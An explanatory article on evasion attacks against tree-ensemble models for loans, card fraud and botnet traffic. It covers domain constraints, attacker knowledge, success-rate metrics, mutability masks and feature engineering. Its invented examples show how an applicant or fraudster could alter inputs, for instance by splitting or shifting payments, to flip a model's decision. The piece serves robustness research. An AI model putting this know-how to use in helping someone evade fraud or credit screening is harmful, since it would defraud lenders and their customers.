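# Evading tree models on tabular data under domain constraints and realistic threat models

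## What does it mean to evade a tree model?

In tabular data, each row describes one item, such as a loan application, card payment or network connection, and each column (a feature) records one fact about it. Banks and security teams often classify such rows with tree ensembles, which add or average the outputs of many decision trees. In an evasion attack, someone tries to change a trained model's decision by changing its input row. For example, a fraudster might split one large payment into smaller ones, or the operator of a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) might change how much traffic each machine sends.

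Early research on evasion dealt mostly with images, where an attacker can change any pixel slightly and still have an image. In tabular data, an altered row must obey domain constraints, the rules that every genuine record satisfies. For example, a loan's monthly instalment follows from its amount, interest rate and term, and a card cannot be partly Visa and partly Mastercard. The attacker also usually controls only some of the columns. The way tree ensembles compute a score adds another difficulty.

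### A score that moves in steps

A decision tree is a series of yes/no tests. Each test compares one feature with a fixed threshold, and the answer determines which test comes next. The series ends at a leaf, which holds a number. A random forest trains many trees on random samples of the data and averages their outputs. Gradient boosting trains trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and sums their outputs. In a boosted classifier, a sigmoid (an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1) then turns the sum into a probability (Cascioli, Devos and colleagues, 2024, *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*). *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) treats both forests and boosted trees as sums of trees, where the decision depends on whether the sum is above some cut-off, usually zero.

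As an invented example, suppose a lender's model adds the outputs of two trees, and the lender declines any applicant whose total is above zero. The first tree outputs −1 if the requested amount is below $10,000. Otherwise, it outputs −0.5 if the applicant is using less than 40% of their card limits and +2 if not. The second tree outputs −1 if the amount is below $8,000 and +1.5 otherwise. Together, the trees divide the space of possible applicants into four rectangles.

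| Requested amount | Card limits in use | First tree | Second tree | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below $8,000 | any | −1 | −1 | −2 | approve |
| $8,000 to $9,999 | any | −1 | +1.5 | +0.5 | decline |
| $10,000 or more | below 40% | −0.5 | +1.5 | +1 | decline |
| $10,000 or more | 40% or more | +2 | +1.5 | +3.5 | decline |

An applicant who wants $12,000 and is using 60% of her card limits has a total of +3.5. Asking for $11,000 or exactly $10,000 doesn't change it. At $9,999 the total drops to +0.5, but the model still declines her. The total then stays the same until she asks for $7,999, when the model approves her. Paying down her cards without asking for less only lowers the total to +1, so the model still declines her.

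*An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) describes models of any size in the same way. Each leaf has a bounding box, the region of inputs that reach it. An input reaches one leaf in each tree, and the boxes of those leaves overlap in a smaller box where the score is constant. Some combinations of leaves are impossible. The lender's trees have three and two leaves, which makes six pairs, but two of those pairs would require an amount that is both under $8,000 and at least $10,000.

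Real models have far more boxes. The fraud models in *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) use 500 trees of depth seven, so each tree has up to 128 leaves. Listing every combination of leaves is infeasible, even though most are empty.

The steps also rule out the standard attack on neural networks, which follows the gradient, the set of slopes that gives the direction in which a small change to the input moves the score fastest. Every slope is zero inside a box, and the slope does not exist on the edge of one. An attack on a tree ensemble therefore needs another way to find which thresholds to cross. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on fraud and credit models, accordingly treats its gradient attack as having no effect on boosted trees and evaluates them with attacks that need no gradient.

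Tree models can still be easy to fool. Kantchelian and colleagues computed the smallest change to a handwritten digit that would alter its classification by tree ensembles, logistic regression, a support vector machine, a small neural network and other models. The tree ensembles were consistently the easiest to evade. But the inputs were images, and the attacker could change every pixel, so the ranking may not carry over to tabular data such as loan records.

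### Where tree models are in use

The best independent evidence on current use comes from bank supervisors. In 2025 the European Central Bank (ECB) and national supervisors held workshops with 13 banks that had reported using AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that the banks relied mainly on decision-tree models for both, while neural networks appeared mainly in fraud detection. The accompanying slides, *AI workshops with banks 2025* (ECB, 2025), give gradient boosting as an example of the established techniques that banks apply to fraud, and record no bank using generative AI for either purpose. The sample is small, the banks were describing their own practices, and the supervisors warn against generalising from the results.

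Researchers assume that companies use boosted trees for fraud detection and credit decisions. Zeng and colleagues argue that boosted trees remain a common production choice for fraud detection, and that a benchmark with only neural networks misses a large part of what companies run. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) is about how a bank should explain a refusal based on a boosted-tree credit model. Low computing requirements are probably part of the appeal. In *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, the 500-tree models trained in about a minute on a laptop without a graphics processor and scored a payment in under five microseconds.

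An attacker who evades the model does not always get the money. According to the ECB slides, credit models mostly support a human decision, although banks sometimes automate small retail loans. Fraud models raise alerts, which investigators follow up. Investigators presumably do not review payments that raise no alert, so their follow-up gives limited protection against evasion.

Banks rarely publish their own records, so researchers reuse the same few public datasets. The figures below come from Zeng and colleagues, except those on CTU-13, which come from *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021).

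| Dataset | What one row describes | Rows | Share that the model should catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | a loan from Lending Club, a US lending platform | 1,340,968 | 20% (not repaid) |
| IEEE-CIS | an online payment | 590,540 | 3.5% (fraud) |
| Sparkov | a simulated card payment | 1,296,675 | 0.6% (fraud) |
| CCFD | a card payment with anonymised features | 284,807 | 0.17% (fraud) |
| CTU-13 | network traffic at a university, some of it from botnets | about 198,000 | 0.74% (botnet) |

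Most CCFD columns are statistical mixtures of the original fields, so outsiders can't tell what they mean or write rules for them, which is why Zeng and colleagues use the dataset as a control. LCLD contains only loans that Lending Club had already accepted, and the model predicts whether the borrower will repay. An attack described as turning a "rejected" LCLD application into an accepted one has therefore changed the model's prediction from default to repayment. Research groups also prepare LCLD differently. Simonetto and colleagues feed their models 47 features, while Zeng and colleagues end up with 188 columns.

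### Starting records and target decisions

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates evasion from poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Poisoning happens during training, when an attacker tampers with the training data or with the model itself. Evasion happens after deployment, and the attacker touches only the input. Kantchelian and colleagues write the attacker's problem like this:

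minimise d(x, x′) subject to c(x′) ≠ c(x)

Here x is the starting record, x′ is the altered record, c is the model's decision, and d measures how far apart the two records are. Many papers use an L-p distance for d, which is a geometric distance between two rows of numbers, but d can also be what the change costs the attacker. In a second version of the problem, there is a fixed perturbation budget, the largest change allowed, and the question is whether any x′ within the budget gets a different decision. Cascioli and colleagues use this version and also require that the model classifies x correctly. This condition makes sense for an attacker too, who has no reason to alter a fraudulent payment that the model already accepts.

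The formula counts any change of decision as a success, even a good customer's application changing from accepted to declined, which no real attacker would want. Work on fraud and credit therefore usually fixes the decision the attacker wants as the target and starts from records in the opposite class. Simonetto and colleagues start from loans in the default class and aim for "accepted", and start from botnet traffic and aim for "legitimate". Their success rates are percentages of the records they attacked, which were 4,000 randomly chosen records from LCLD and 389 from CTU-13.

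### What the attacker knows about the model

NIST defines a white-box attacker as one who knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's architecture. For a tree ensemble, this includes every threshold and leaf value, which together give a complete map of the boxes. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works internally but can submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as knowing which features the model uses and having similar data to practise on.

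Whether a black-box attacker sees a score or only a decision makes a large difference with trees. If the applicant in the example could see her score, she would notice it fall from +3.5 to +0.5 at $9,999 and know that she was getting closer to approval. If she sees only "declined", she can cut her request by $4,000 without learning whether it helped.

Authors use these labels differently. Simonetto and colleagues call their search attack, MoEvA2, grey-box. It needs the domain constraints and the model's probability for any record it proposes, but no access to the model's internals, so others might well call it black-box. It is safer to check what information an attack uses than to rely on its label.

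NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical and white-box attacks a test against the worst case. Kantchelian and colleagues gave their attacker full information so that they could measure the weakness of the model itself. Knowing a model does not give an attacker control over its inputs. For example, someone who has memorised every threshold in a credit model still cannot edit their file at the credit bureau.

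### Three success rates

Papers measure "attack success" in different ways, which can give very different results for the same model. Most of these measures are one of three rates, each calculated as a share of the starting records.

- The gross success rate is the share for which the attack changes the decision, whether or not the altered record is valid.
- The post-filter success rate is the share for which an attack that ignores the constraints happens to produce a valid record that changes the decision.
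- The constrained success rate is the share for which an attack that takes the constraints into account during its search finds a valid record that changes the decision.

Simonetto and colleagues report all three for a random forest on LCLD. An existing attack that does not account for the constraints changed the decision for 11.86% of starting records, but none of the altered records was valid, so its post-filter rate was zero. MoEvA2, which includes the constraints in its search, found valid evasions for 41.51% of starting records.

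The constrained rate is the highest because each rate measures one particular attack, and MoEvA2 is much better at searching this forest. With validity ignored, it changed the decision for 61.84% of the same records. Valid evasions are a subset of all evasions, so the post-filter rate can never exceed the gross rate within one set of attack results, but one attack's constrained rate can exceed another attack's gross rate. A constrained rate is also only a lower bound, because valid evasions may exist that the search did not find.

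The post-filter rate of zero is the figure most likely to mislead. Someone who saw only that rate would conclude that the forest was safe, when the attack was merely bad at producing valid loans. Zeng and colleagues make the same point about their own benchmark, whose three protocols correspond closely to the three rates. However, their "filtered success rate" is the share of changed decisions that are valid, whereas the post-filter rate is a share of all starting records. If an attack changes 10 decisions out of 1,000, and 9 of the altered records are valid, its filtered success rate is 90% and its post-filter success rate is 0.9%.

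Evasion rates also depend on the type of model attacked. Simonetto and colleagues ran MoEvA2 on LCLD against a neural network and the forest, with the same perturbation budget. It found valid evasions for 97.48% of starting records against the neural network, more than twice its rate against the forest. Much of the research on constrained attacks has tested only neural networks, and its results cannot replace measurements on trees.

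## Which rules must an altered record obey?

A constrained success rate depends on which rules the researchers enforced. Two groups can attack the same random forest on the same loans and get different rates because one group left out the instalment formula. Whether a record is valid does not depend on the classifier being attacked.

### Kinds of rule

The loan and web-address examples below come from Simonetto and colleagues. The other two come from *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* by Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, who attacked a random forest that the bank BGL BNP Paribas used for approving overdrafts.

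| Kind of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Type or allowed values | A customer's risk level is a whole number from 1 to 10. |
| Bound | Income is positive. |
| Linear relation | A web address is at least as long as the hostname inside it. |
| Non-linear relation | A loan's instalment follows from its amount, interest rate and term. |
| If-then rule | If a web address contains "http", it also contains a slash. |

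Types, allowed values and bounds each concern one column, so an attack can satisfy them by limiting the values it tries in that column. The other rules in the table are relational constraints, where a change in one column may require a change in another. A relation is linear if it only adds up features multiplied by fixed numbers. The instalment formula is non-linear because it multiplies features by each other and raises one of them to a power.

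One-hot encoding spreads a categorical feature over several columns, exactly one of which must be 1 and the rest 0. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) groups this rule with types and ranges as "structure" constraints, because it follows from how an engineer laid out the table. Its "relation" constraints come from how the recorded facts depend on each other. For example, if 100% of a web page's links are empty, 20% of them can't lead to other sites.

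Researchers often list other requirements alongside these. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, count immutability as a type of constraint, but a loan application with two credit inquiries is a valid record even if an applicant with five can't produce it. Ghamizi and colleagues treated only overdrafts above 1,000 currency units as relevant, although smaller overdrafts exist.

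An altered record can also be valid but useless to the attacker, as when botnet traffic no longer does any harm. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) deals with this by keeping each feature within the range seen in real examples of the same class. If the attacker starts from a flood of packets, the packet rate must stay within the range of known floods. Requirements like these vary between attackers, so it helps to list them separately from rules that don't, such as the instalment formula.

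### A loan with linked fields

As an invented example, suppose a lender's model has three trees with one split each. Each tree adds +1 if its condition holds and −1 otherwise, and the lender rejects the application if the total is positive. The conditions are:

- the amount exceeds $14,000
- the monthly instalment exceeds $400
- the credit bureau shows more than 3 recent inquiries

The applicant asks for $15,000 over 36 months at 1% a month and has 5 inquiries. The lender offers only 36-month and 60-month loans. Simonetto and colleagues give the formula that links the instalment I to the amount L, the monthly rate R and the number of months T:

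I = L × R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)

For this applicant, it gives about $498. All three conditions hold, so the total is +3. The applicant can't remove the inquiries, so that tree always adds +1 and the other two must both switch to −1.

| Attempt | Amount | Months | Instalment | Total | Decision | Valid record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original application | $15,000 | 36 | $498 | +3 | reject | yes |
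| Edit amount and instalment separately | $14,000 | 36 | $400 | −1 | accept | no |
| Cut the amount, recompute the instalment | $14,000 | 36 | $465 | +1 | reject | yes |
| Cut the amount further | $12,043 | 36 | $400 | −1 | accept | yes |
| Extend the term only | $15,000 | 60 | $334 | +1 | reject | yes |
| Cut the amount and extend the term | $14,000 | 60 | $311 | −1 | accept | yes |

An attack that treats the columns as independent finds the second row and counts it as a success. But no such loan exists, because $14,000 over 36 months at 1% costs $465 a month, and the model still rejects the application at that payment.

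The applicant can still evade the model under the formula, but the formula changes which evasions are possible. If the term stays at 36 months, the applicant has to give up $2,957 of the loan instead of $1,000. If the term can change, giving up $1,000 is enough again, as long as the attack includes the term in its search. The term appears in none of the three trees and affects the decision only through the instalment, so an attack that selects changes using only the model's thresholds would leave it unchanged.

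### Writing the rules down

To enforce rules like these automatically, a program needs them in a fixed form. Simonetto and colleagues reviewed the constraints in earlier research and designed a small grammar to cover them:

ω := ω₁ ∧ ω₂ | ω₁ ∨ ω₂ | ψ₁ ⪰ ψ₂ | f ∈ {ψ₁, …, ψₖ}

ψ := c | f | ψ₁ ⊕ ψ₂ | xᵢ

The vertical bars separate alternatives. The first line defines a rule, ω. A rule can be two rules joined by "and" (∧) or "or" (∨), a comparison between two numerical expressions, or a list of values that a feature may take. The symbol ⪰ stands for any of <, ≤, =, ≠, ≥ and >. The second line defines an expression, ψ. It can be a constant c, a feature f, two expressions joined by +, −, × or ÷, or xᵢ, a feature's value in the original record.

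The term xᵢ lets a rule refer to the attacker's original record. For example, the CTU-13 rules forbid the attacker from reducing the number of connections, which one could write as "connections ≥ original connections". The rule "inquiries = original inquiries" keeps the inquiries column unchanged. The earlier grammar of Ghamizi and colleagues has no such term, so they handle unchangeable columns separately.

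The grammar has no "if", but "if A then B" means the same as "not A, or B". It also has no powers, and the instalment formula in the loan example needs (1 + R)^T. The grammar can still express this rule as two cases with the powers written as repeated multiplication. Either the term is 36 and the instalment equals one expression, or the term is 60 and the instalment equals another.

Simonetto and colleagues then turn each rule into a penalty, a number that is zero when the record obeys the rule and grows as the record moves further from obeying it. Search attacks use the penalty to distinguish records that almost obey the rule from those that are far from obeying it.

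| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| A and B | penalty of A + penalty of B |
| A or B | the smaller of the two penalties |
| a ∈ {a₁, …, aₖ} | distance from a to the nearest allowed value |
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) |
| a < b | max(0, a − b + τ), where τ is a tiny positive number |
| a = b | absolute value of a − b |

Swapping the two sides of a comparison turns > into < and ≥ into ≤, so the table covers those too. It has no row for ≠, but a ≠ b is the same as "a < b or a > b".

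The loan that the attacker edited field by field has an amount of $14,000, a term of 36 months and an instalment of $400. The formula gives an instalment of $465, so the penalty is |400 − 465| = 65. It falls to zero if the attacker raises the instalment to $465 or cuts the amount to about $12,043. The attacker cannot tell from the penalty which of these repairs keeps the model's decision on "accept".

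For a second example, suppose an attack produces a record with 0.5 in both the Visa and Mastercard columns. The rule that the columns sum to 1 gives a penalty of 0, so a check using only that rule would accept the record. The rule that each column must be 0 or 1 gives a penalty of 0.5 per column, because each value is 0.5 away from the nearest allowed value. The total penalty is 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

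The wording of a rule can also change the size of its penalty. Consider "if the address contains 'http', it contains a slash", written as "http count ≤ 0, or slash count > 0". An address with one "http" and no slash gets a penalty of 1 for the first part and τ for the second. The rule's penalty is the smaller of the two, τ, which is close to zero even though the address clearly breaks the rule. A program that ignores tiny penalties as rounding errors would accept the address. Writing the second part as "slash count ≥ 1" raises the rule's penalty to 1.

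Equations have the opposite problem. The exact instalment on the original loan is $498.2146, but a lender would record $498.21. The penalty is then about half a cent, and a program that requires a penalty of exactly zero would reject a genuine loan. Anyone enforcing such a formula therefore needs to allow some tolerance, and should report how much.

Penalties also add up across rules, so units matter. An instalment that is off by $65 would count far more than a term that is off by 9 months, only because 65 is the larger number. Simonetto and colleagues define their features on a scale from 0 to 1, which reduces this problem.

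### How long the lists are

Simonetto and colleagues wrote rule lists for four datasets. The table shows how many relational constraints each list contains. It also shows the number of web-address features, which comes from *Constrained Adaptive Attack*.

| Dataset | Features | Relational constraints | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD (loans) | 47 | 10 | 3 linear, 7 non-linear |
| CTU-13 (network traffic) | 756 | 360 | 326 linear, 34 non-linear |
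| Malware (Windows programs) | 24,222 | 7 | 4 linear, 3 non-linear |
| URL (phishing addresses) | 63 | 14 | 7 linear, 7 if-then |

LCLD also has 94 boundary conditions, a minimum and a maximum for each of the 47 features. These are the lowest and highest values in the training data, which had about 915,000 loans. An applicant who earns slightly more than anyone in that sample would break a rule, even though such people exist. With so many loans, these bounds probably exclude few realistic attacks, but bounds taken from a small dataset could exclude many.

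The number of rules is a poor measure of how restrictive they are. An equation such as the instalment formula fixes one column once the others are set, while an inequality usually leaves a range of values open. Even a long list of rules can be incomplete, and a short one can leave out a lot. Seven relations, for example, are unlikely to capture everything a Windows program with 24,222 recorded features needs to run.

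Papers also label the same rules differently. *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, which shares its first author with the earlier paper, describes all 360 CTU-13 constraints and all 14 web-address constraints as linear. The labels may differ because some rules can be written in either linear or non-linear form. For example, "bytes divided by packets is at most 1,500" contains a division, but "bytes are at most 1,500 times packets" means the same thing and is linear. The difference matters when choosing a solver, so papers should include the full rules as well as their number.

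### Where the rules come from

Many rules come from the real object a record describes or from how an engineer computed its columns. *Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems* (Simonetto, 2024) gives a banking example of each. A valid transaction has a positive amount by definition, and a customer's smallest transaction can't exceed their average transaction because both figures are calculated from the same history. A tester who didn't build the table can easily overlook the second kind of rule.

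A database schema and the code that prepares the data supply types, allowed values and one-hot blocks with almost no extra work. Identifying relations between features usually takes someone who knows the business. At BGL BNP Paribas, the overdraft model reads 46 features drawn from about a dozen sources, and some of them depend on each other. Ghamizi and colleagues give the example of an indebtedness rate, the monthly credit repayment divided by monthly income. They could not publish the bank's actual features or rules, so their examples are stand-ins of similar complexity, and outsiders can't check whether the real list of rules is complete.

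Writing such lists by hand takes time for every new dataset, which is why some researchers have tried to learn them from the records.

### Rules mined from data

Sheatsley and colleagues use an algorithm by Leslie Valiant. It starts with every rule of a certain form, deletes each one that some genuine record breaks, and keeps the rest as the list.

They illustrate it with network traffic, where one column gives the protocol (TCP or UDP) and the other gives the service (SSH, DNS or NTP). Suppose the records contain SSH over TCP, DNS over TCP, DNS over UDP and NTP over UDP. Two rules survive:

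- the protocol is TCP, or the service is DNS or NTP
- the protocol is UDP, or the service is SSH or DNS

Together they rule out SSH over UDP and NTP over TCP, the two combinations that never appeared. The algorithm can't distinguish impossible combinations from those merely absent from the sample.

How much the learned rules generalise depends on their form. In another example from Sheatsley and colleagues, two features have four possible values each, which makes 16 combinations, and the data contain four of them. If each part of a rule can contain only one value, the surviving rule allows 7 combinations. If each part can contain two values, the surviving rules allow 5, and with three values they allow only the 4 already in the data. An attacker who had to obey the three-value rules could only submit copies of old records. Sheatsley and colleagues therefore use the single-value form, which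 leaves the attacker the most freedom.

Even so, they obtained 5,330 rules for NSL-KDD, an old network-intrusion dataset, and 1,995 for a set of phishing websites. Some of the rules are facts about networks. For example, a refused connection carries zero bytes, because the dataset counts bytes only after the connection opens. Others describe how past attackers behaved. One rule requires connections with certain errors to be spread over several destinations, a pattern that came almost entirely from attackers scanning a network. A future attacker could scan differently, and one who wants to evade a detector has a good reason to.

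Sheatsley and colleagues mined 5,874 rules from the NSL-KDD training records alone, but only 5,330 from the full dataset. Adding records can eliminate rules, so the drop suggests that hundreds of the 5,874 were accidents of the training sample. Among genuine test records, 1.7% in NSL-KDD and 0.45% in the phishing dataset broke at least one rule. These rates are low, but the datasets were also small. The researchers had cut NSL-KDD from 41 features to 11, partly because mining time grows exponentially with the number of features.

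Ben-Tov and colleagues mine a different form of rule, the denial constraint, which lists conditions that cannot all hold for a pair of records. An invented example is "no two customers have the same postcode but different countries". Their program tests an altered record by pairing it with records from the training data. Their mining tool keeps a rule even if up to 1% of the data break it, so that one mistyped record doesn't make the tool discard a useful rule.

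They then measured the completeness and soundness of several lists on a bank-marketing dataset, which records whether customers bought a product. Completeness is the share of genuine test records that obey the whole list. To measure soundness, they took records that obeyed the list, altered each to break one of four hand-written rules, and counted how often the altered record violated the mined list.

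| List of mined rules | Number of rules | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's algorithm | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Denial constraints, small list | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints, chosen list | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints, large list | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

A list of 51,000 rules missed more than nine in ten of the deliberate errors, and 100 denial constraints performed about the same. The largest list caught every error but rejected about 86% of genuine customers. The chosen list has the best balance between catching errors and accepting genuine customers, though it still rejects more than one genuine customer in ten.

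The soundness figures depend on the four hand-written rules, and two of those are doubtful. One requires students to be single and at most 35 years old, but 0.2% of the records break it. Another requires administrative staff to have a secondary education. Every record in the data fits this rule, but a university graduate can work in an office. A mined list that correctly accepted a married student would get a lower score.

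### Missing rules and false rules

If the list of rules omits a true one, impossible records can count as successful evasions, which makes the model look weaker than it is. A false rule makes the model look stronger than it is, because the attack has to discard real evasions.

The loan example shows both. Suppose the attacker will give up at most $2,000 of the loan. With the correct rules, they can succeed by asking for $14,000 over 60 months. If the list lacks the instalment formula, an attack may instead report the impossible 36-month loan with a $400 instalment. The applicant is still correctly counted as a success, because the 60-month evasion exists, but the reported evasion would fail in practice. If the lender offered only 36-month loans, counting the applicant as a success would also be wrong. Suppose instead that a mining tool is run on a small sample in which every loan under $15,000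 ran for 36 months, and it turns this pattern into a rule. The rule excludes the 60-month evasion, and the next one requires giving up $2,957, which is over the attacker's limit. The researcher then wrongly concludes that this applicant can't evade the model.

A missing rule doesn't always change the conclusion. The example assumes that the rate stays at 1% a month, but a lender might charge a higher rate for a longer loan. At 60 months, the instalment on $14,000 stays below $400 until the rate reaches almost 2% a month, so the evasion would still work after a fairly large increase.

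These directions hold only if the attack finds every available evasion, because a rule can seem protective when a weak attack has simply missed some. Sheatsley and colleagues found that enforcing mined rules restored up to 34% of model accuracy under attack, and concluded that constraints make models more robust. Ben-Tov and colleagues dispute this. They mined the same form of rule from the same phishing data and ran several attacks on their own model. A tuned version of a standard gradient attack found rule-abiding evasions for 67.1% of records, and their own attack found them for 87.6%. Both groups tested only neural networks on these data, but the measurements of the mined lists are also relevant to tree ensembles because they involve no classifier.

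False rules are fairly easy to detect by testing the list on genuine records that weren't used to make it and counting how many fail. In such a test, the denial constraints that Ben-Tov and colleagues used rejected 4.6% of genuine records in the phishing dataset and 15.3% in Adult, a dataset about people's incomes. An attack that produced one of those rejected records would have counted as a failure.

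Missing rules are harder to detect, because genuine records obey them too. The surest check is to try to build the real object that an altered record describes. Ben-Tov and colleagues did this with 11 phishing websites, editing each page and its address by hand to try to match the altered record. Up to about 55% of the sites evaded their neural network. Adding the mined rules to the attack did not improve on simply changing as few features as possible. The rules covered obvious facts, such as an address having no more digits than characters, but missed subtler links between the proportions of different kinds of hyperlink. As a result, some records that passed every mined rule still described pages that nobody could write.

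## What can a real attacker change and know?

A record can obey every domain constraint, yet an attacker may still be unable to produce it. Ghamizi and colleagues give the example of a bank customer's risk level. Any whole number from 1 to 10 is valid, but the bank sets it. In their tests on the overdraft model, the attacker could change 16 of the 46 features. The 30 immutable features still matter because they determine where each attack starts. Two customers requesting the same overdraft can need very different changes to get it approved, and for one of them no change may be enough.

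### Who controls which fields

For loans, Zeng and colleagues separate the fields that borrowers report themselves from the records that credit bureaus and lenders keep. For card payments, *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) lists common tactics used by fraudsters. Most of the research team worked at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. The botnet row below and most of the "influences" column are inferences from how banks and network monitors build their records.

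| Attacker | Controls directly | Influences through behaviour | Belongs to an institution or someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applicant | requested amount, term, purpose, stated income | card balances, recent credit inquiries, repayment history | the credit bureau's file, the lender's internal scores |
| Card fraudster | payment amount and time, choice of stolen card, apparent location | the card's running totals, counts and averages | the cardholder's earlier payments, a large merchant's totals, internal risk scores |
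| Botnet operator | what each hijacked machine sends, when and how often | connection counts and average sizes over a period | traffic from other machines, replies from other people's servers |

How hard some fields are to change depends on what the institution checks. An applicant can type any income into a form, but if the lender asks for payslips, changing that field means forging a document. An applicant can also change some fields by waiting. For example, if the model counts only the last six months of credit inquiries, older ones drop out.

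### Mutability masks

A mutability mask turns one attacker's row of this table into numbers. It has a 1 for every column that the attacker may change and a 0 for every column that they may not. Zeng and colleagues multiply each change that the attack proposes by the mask:

Δ ← m ⊙ Δ

Here Δ is the list of proposed changes, m is the mask, and ⊙ means multiplying column by column. To build m, they first decide which raw fields are mutable, then copy each field's mask value to all the columns made from that field. In this invented example, the applicant can change the amount and purpose of a loan but not the credit bureau's rating.

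| Column | Mask | Proposed change | Change after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 1 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Purpose: car | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Purpose: wedding | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Purpose: medical | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bureau rating: good | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Bureau rating: poor | 0 | −1 | 0 |

All the columns of a one-hot block need the same mask value. Suppose a tester freezes only the "medical" loan purpose, because claiming it requires a hospital bill. This correctly stops a car buyer from switching to it. But an applicant who starts with a medical loan has a 1 in the frozen column, so can't switch to anything else. A list of allowed switches would handle both applicants.

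A masked attack can still produce an invalid record, such as a loan that is half for a car and half for a wedding. Zeng and colleagues therefore repair the record after each masked step. In a one-hot block, they set the largest value to 1 and the rest to 0. For loans, they recompute the instalment from the amount, rate and term.

The order of the mask and the repair matters for computed fields. An applicant doesn't set the instalment, so a tester might reasonably give it a 0 in the mask. If the repair comes after the mask, the instalment still changes with the amount. If the tester holds the instalment fixed throughout, almost every other loan becomes invalid. For the earlier example of $15,000 over 36 months at 1% a month, the only other loan with the same $498 instalment is about $22,400 over 60 months.

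Masks also ignore direction, so a limit such as the CTU-13 ban on reducing the number of connections still needs its own rule.

For tree ensembles, immutable features simplify the attacker's problem. Every test on such a feature has a fixed result for a given record, so each tree shrinks to the branches the attacker can still reach. If those branches can't bring the ensemble's total score across the cut-off, no evasion exists for that record. Masks that hold features fixed can raise or lower measured results, as Zeng and colleagues found when attacking a neural network.

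### One payment changes many columns

Besides the payment itself, fraud models usually use profiles, which are totals, counts and averages over the recent payments of a card or merchant. Melo and colleagues used data with about 250 features, including profiles, that experts had engineered for a production system. A fraudster can't set a profile's value directly, but each payment they make affects it.

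Suppose that 12 payments on a card in the last hour total 1,200, and the latest payment is for 100. Melo and colleagues use the amounts 1,200 and 100 to show how the hourly total changes. The other figures are invented, and the third row assumes no payments in between.

| Change to the latest payment | Hourly total | Hourly count | Hourly average | Payment ÷ average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 12 | 100 | 1.00 |
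| Cut the amount to 50 | 1,150 | 12 | 95.83 | 0.52 |
| Pay two hours later | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Use another stolen card | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1.00 |

If a tree tests whether the hourly total is above 1,175, cutting the payment to 50 changes the result. An attack that holds the total fixed would miss this, while one that edits the total freely would ignore the other payments that contribute to it. Melo and colleagues point out that raising a card's daily count from 5 to 12 would mean moving several other payments into the same 24 hours, which would change those payments' profiles too.

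Ghamizi and colleagues treated all features that aggregate data over time as immutable. This is reasonable if one request barely changes an aggregate over a long history, but it would be wrong for the hourly total above.

Melo and colleagues start from a fraudulent payment, change its raw fields and update the engineered features in four steps:

1. They change categories and numbers such as location. Linked fields change together, so a new latitude comes with a new longitude from an area that has enough payments in the data.
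2. They move the payment by up to a week and update the profiles that depend on its time.
3. They change the amount to between 2% and five times the original and update the totals. For a sum, they only need to add the difference.
4. They change the card, which resets its profiles. A "card reset" changes only the card's identifier, while a "card switch" also copies the issuer and other details from another card in the data.

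Ratios and similar features then follow by ordinary arithmetic.

Moving a payment in time is the hardest part, because an exact update would require regrouping the records at every attempt. For profiles that cover many payments, such as a large merchant's monthly count, Melo and colleagues assumed one payment makes little difference and looked up the average value at the new time. For profiles that cover few payments, they trained boosted-tree models to predict the new values from the old ones and the length of the delay. They discarded the profiles that these models predicted badly, which did not significantly reduce the fraud model's performance. Even with these shortcuts, attacks that included timing took four times as long, so they left timing out when comparing search methods.

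The fraud model is itself a boosted-tree ensemble, so a predicted total that is slightly wrong can fall on the wrong side of a threshold, and the evasion may not work in practice. A tester can check this by recomputing the profiles exactly for the successful records only. The method also changes one payment at a time, so it does not cover a fraudster who splits a large payment into several small ones.

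### Rows that match no real object

An attack can update every derived column and still produce a row that matches nothing anyone could create. The attack searches in feature space, the table of numbers the model reads, but the attacker has to act in problem space, where the real payments and network connections are. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes the link between them as a function φ that maps an object z to a row x = φ(z). This function often can't be reversed, because several objects may produce the same row and some rows come from no object.

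They list four things to specify for any real attack. The examples here are invented.

- **Available transformations:** what the attacker can do to the object. A botnet operator can send extra traffic but can't delete a reply that someone else's server has sent.
- **Preserved semantics:** what the object must still do. If an instruction to a hijacked machine takes 500 bytes, a 300-byte connection is useless to the operator, even though many genuine connections are that small.
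- **Plausibility:** whether the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing:** whether the change survives what happens before the model sees it. Asking for $7,999 to stay under an $8,000 threshold achieves nothing if the lender rounds requests to the nearest $25.

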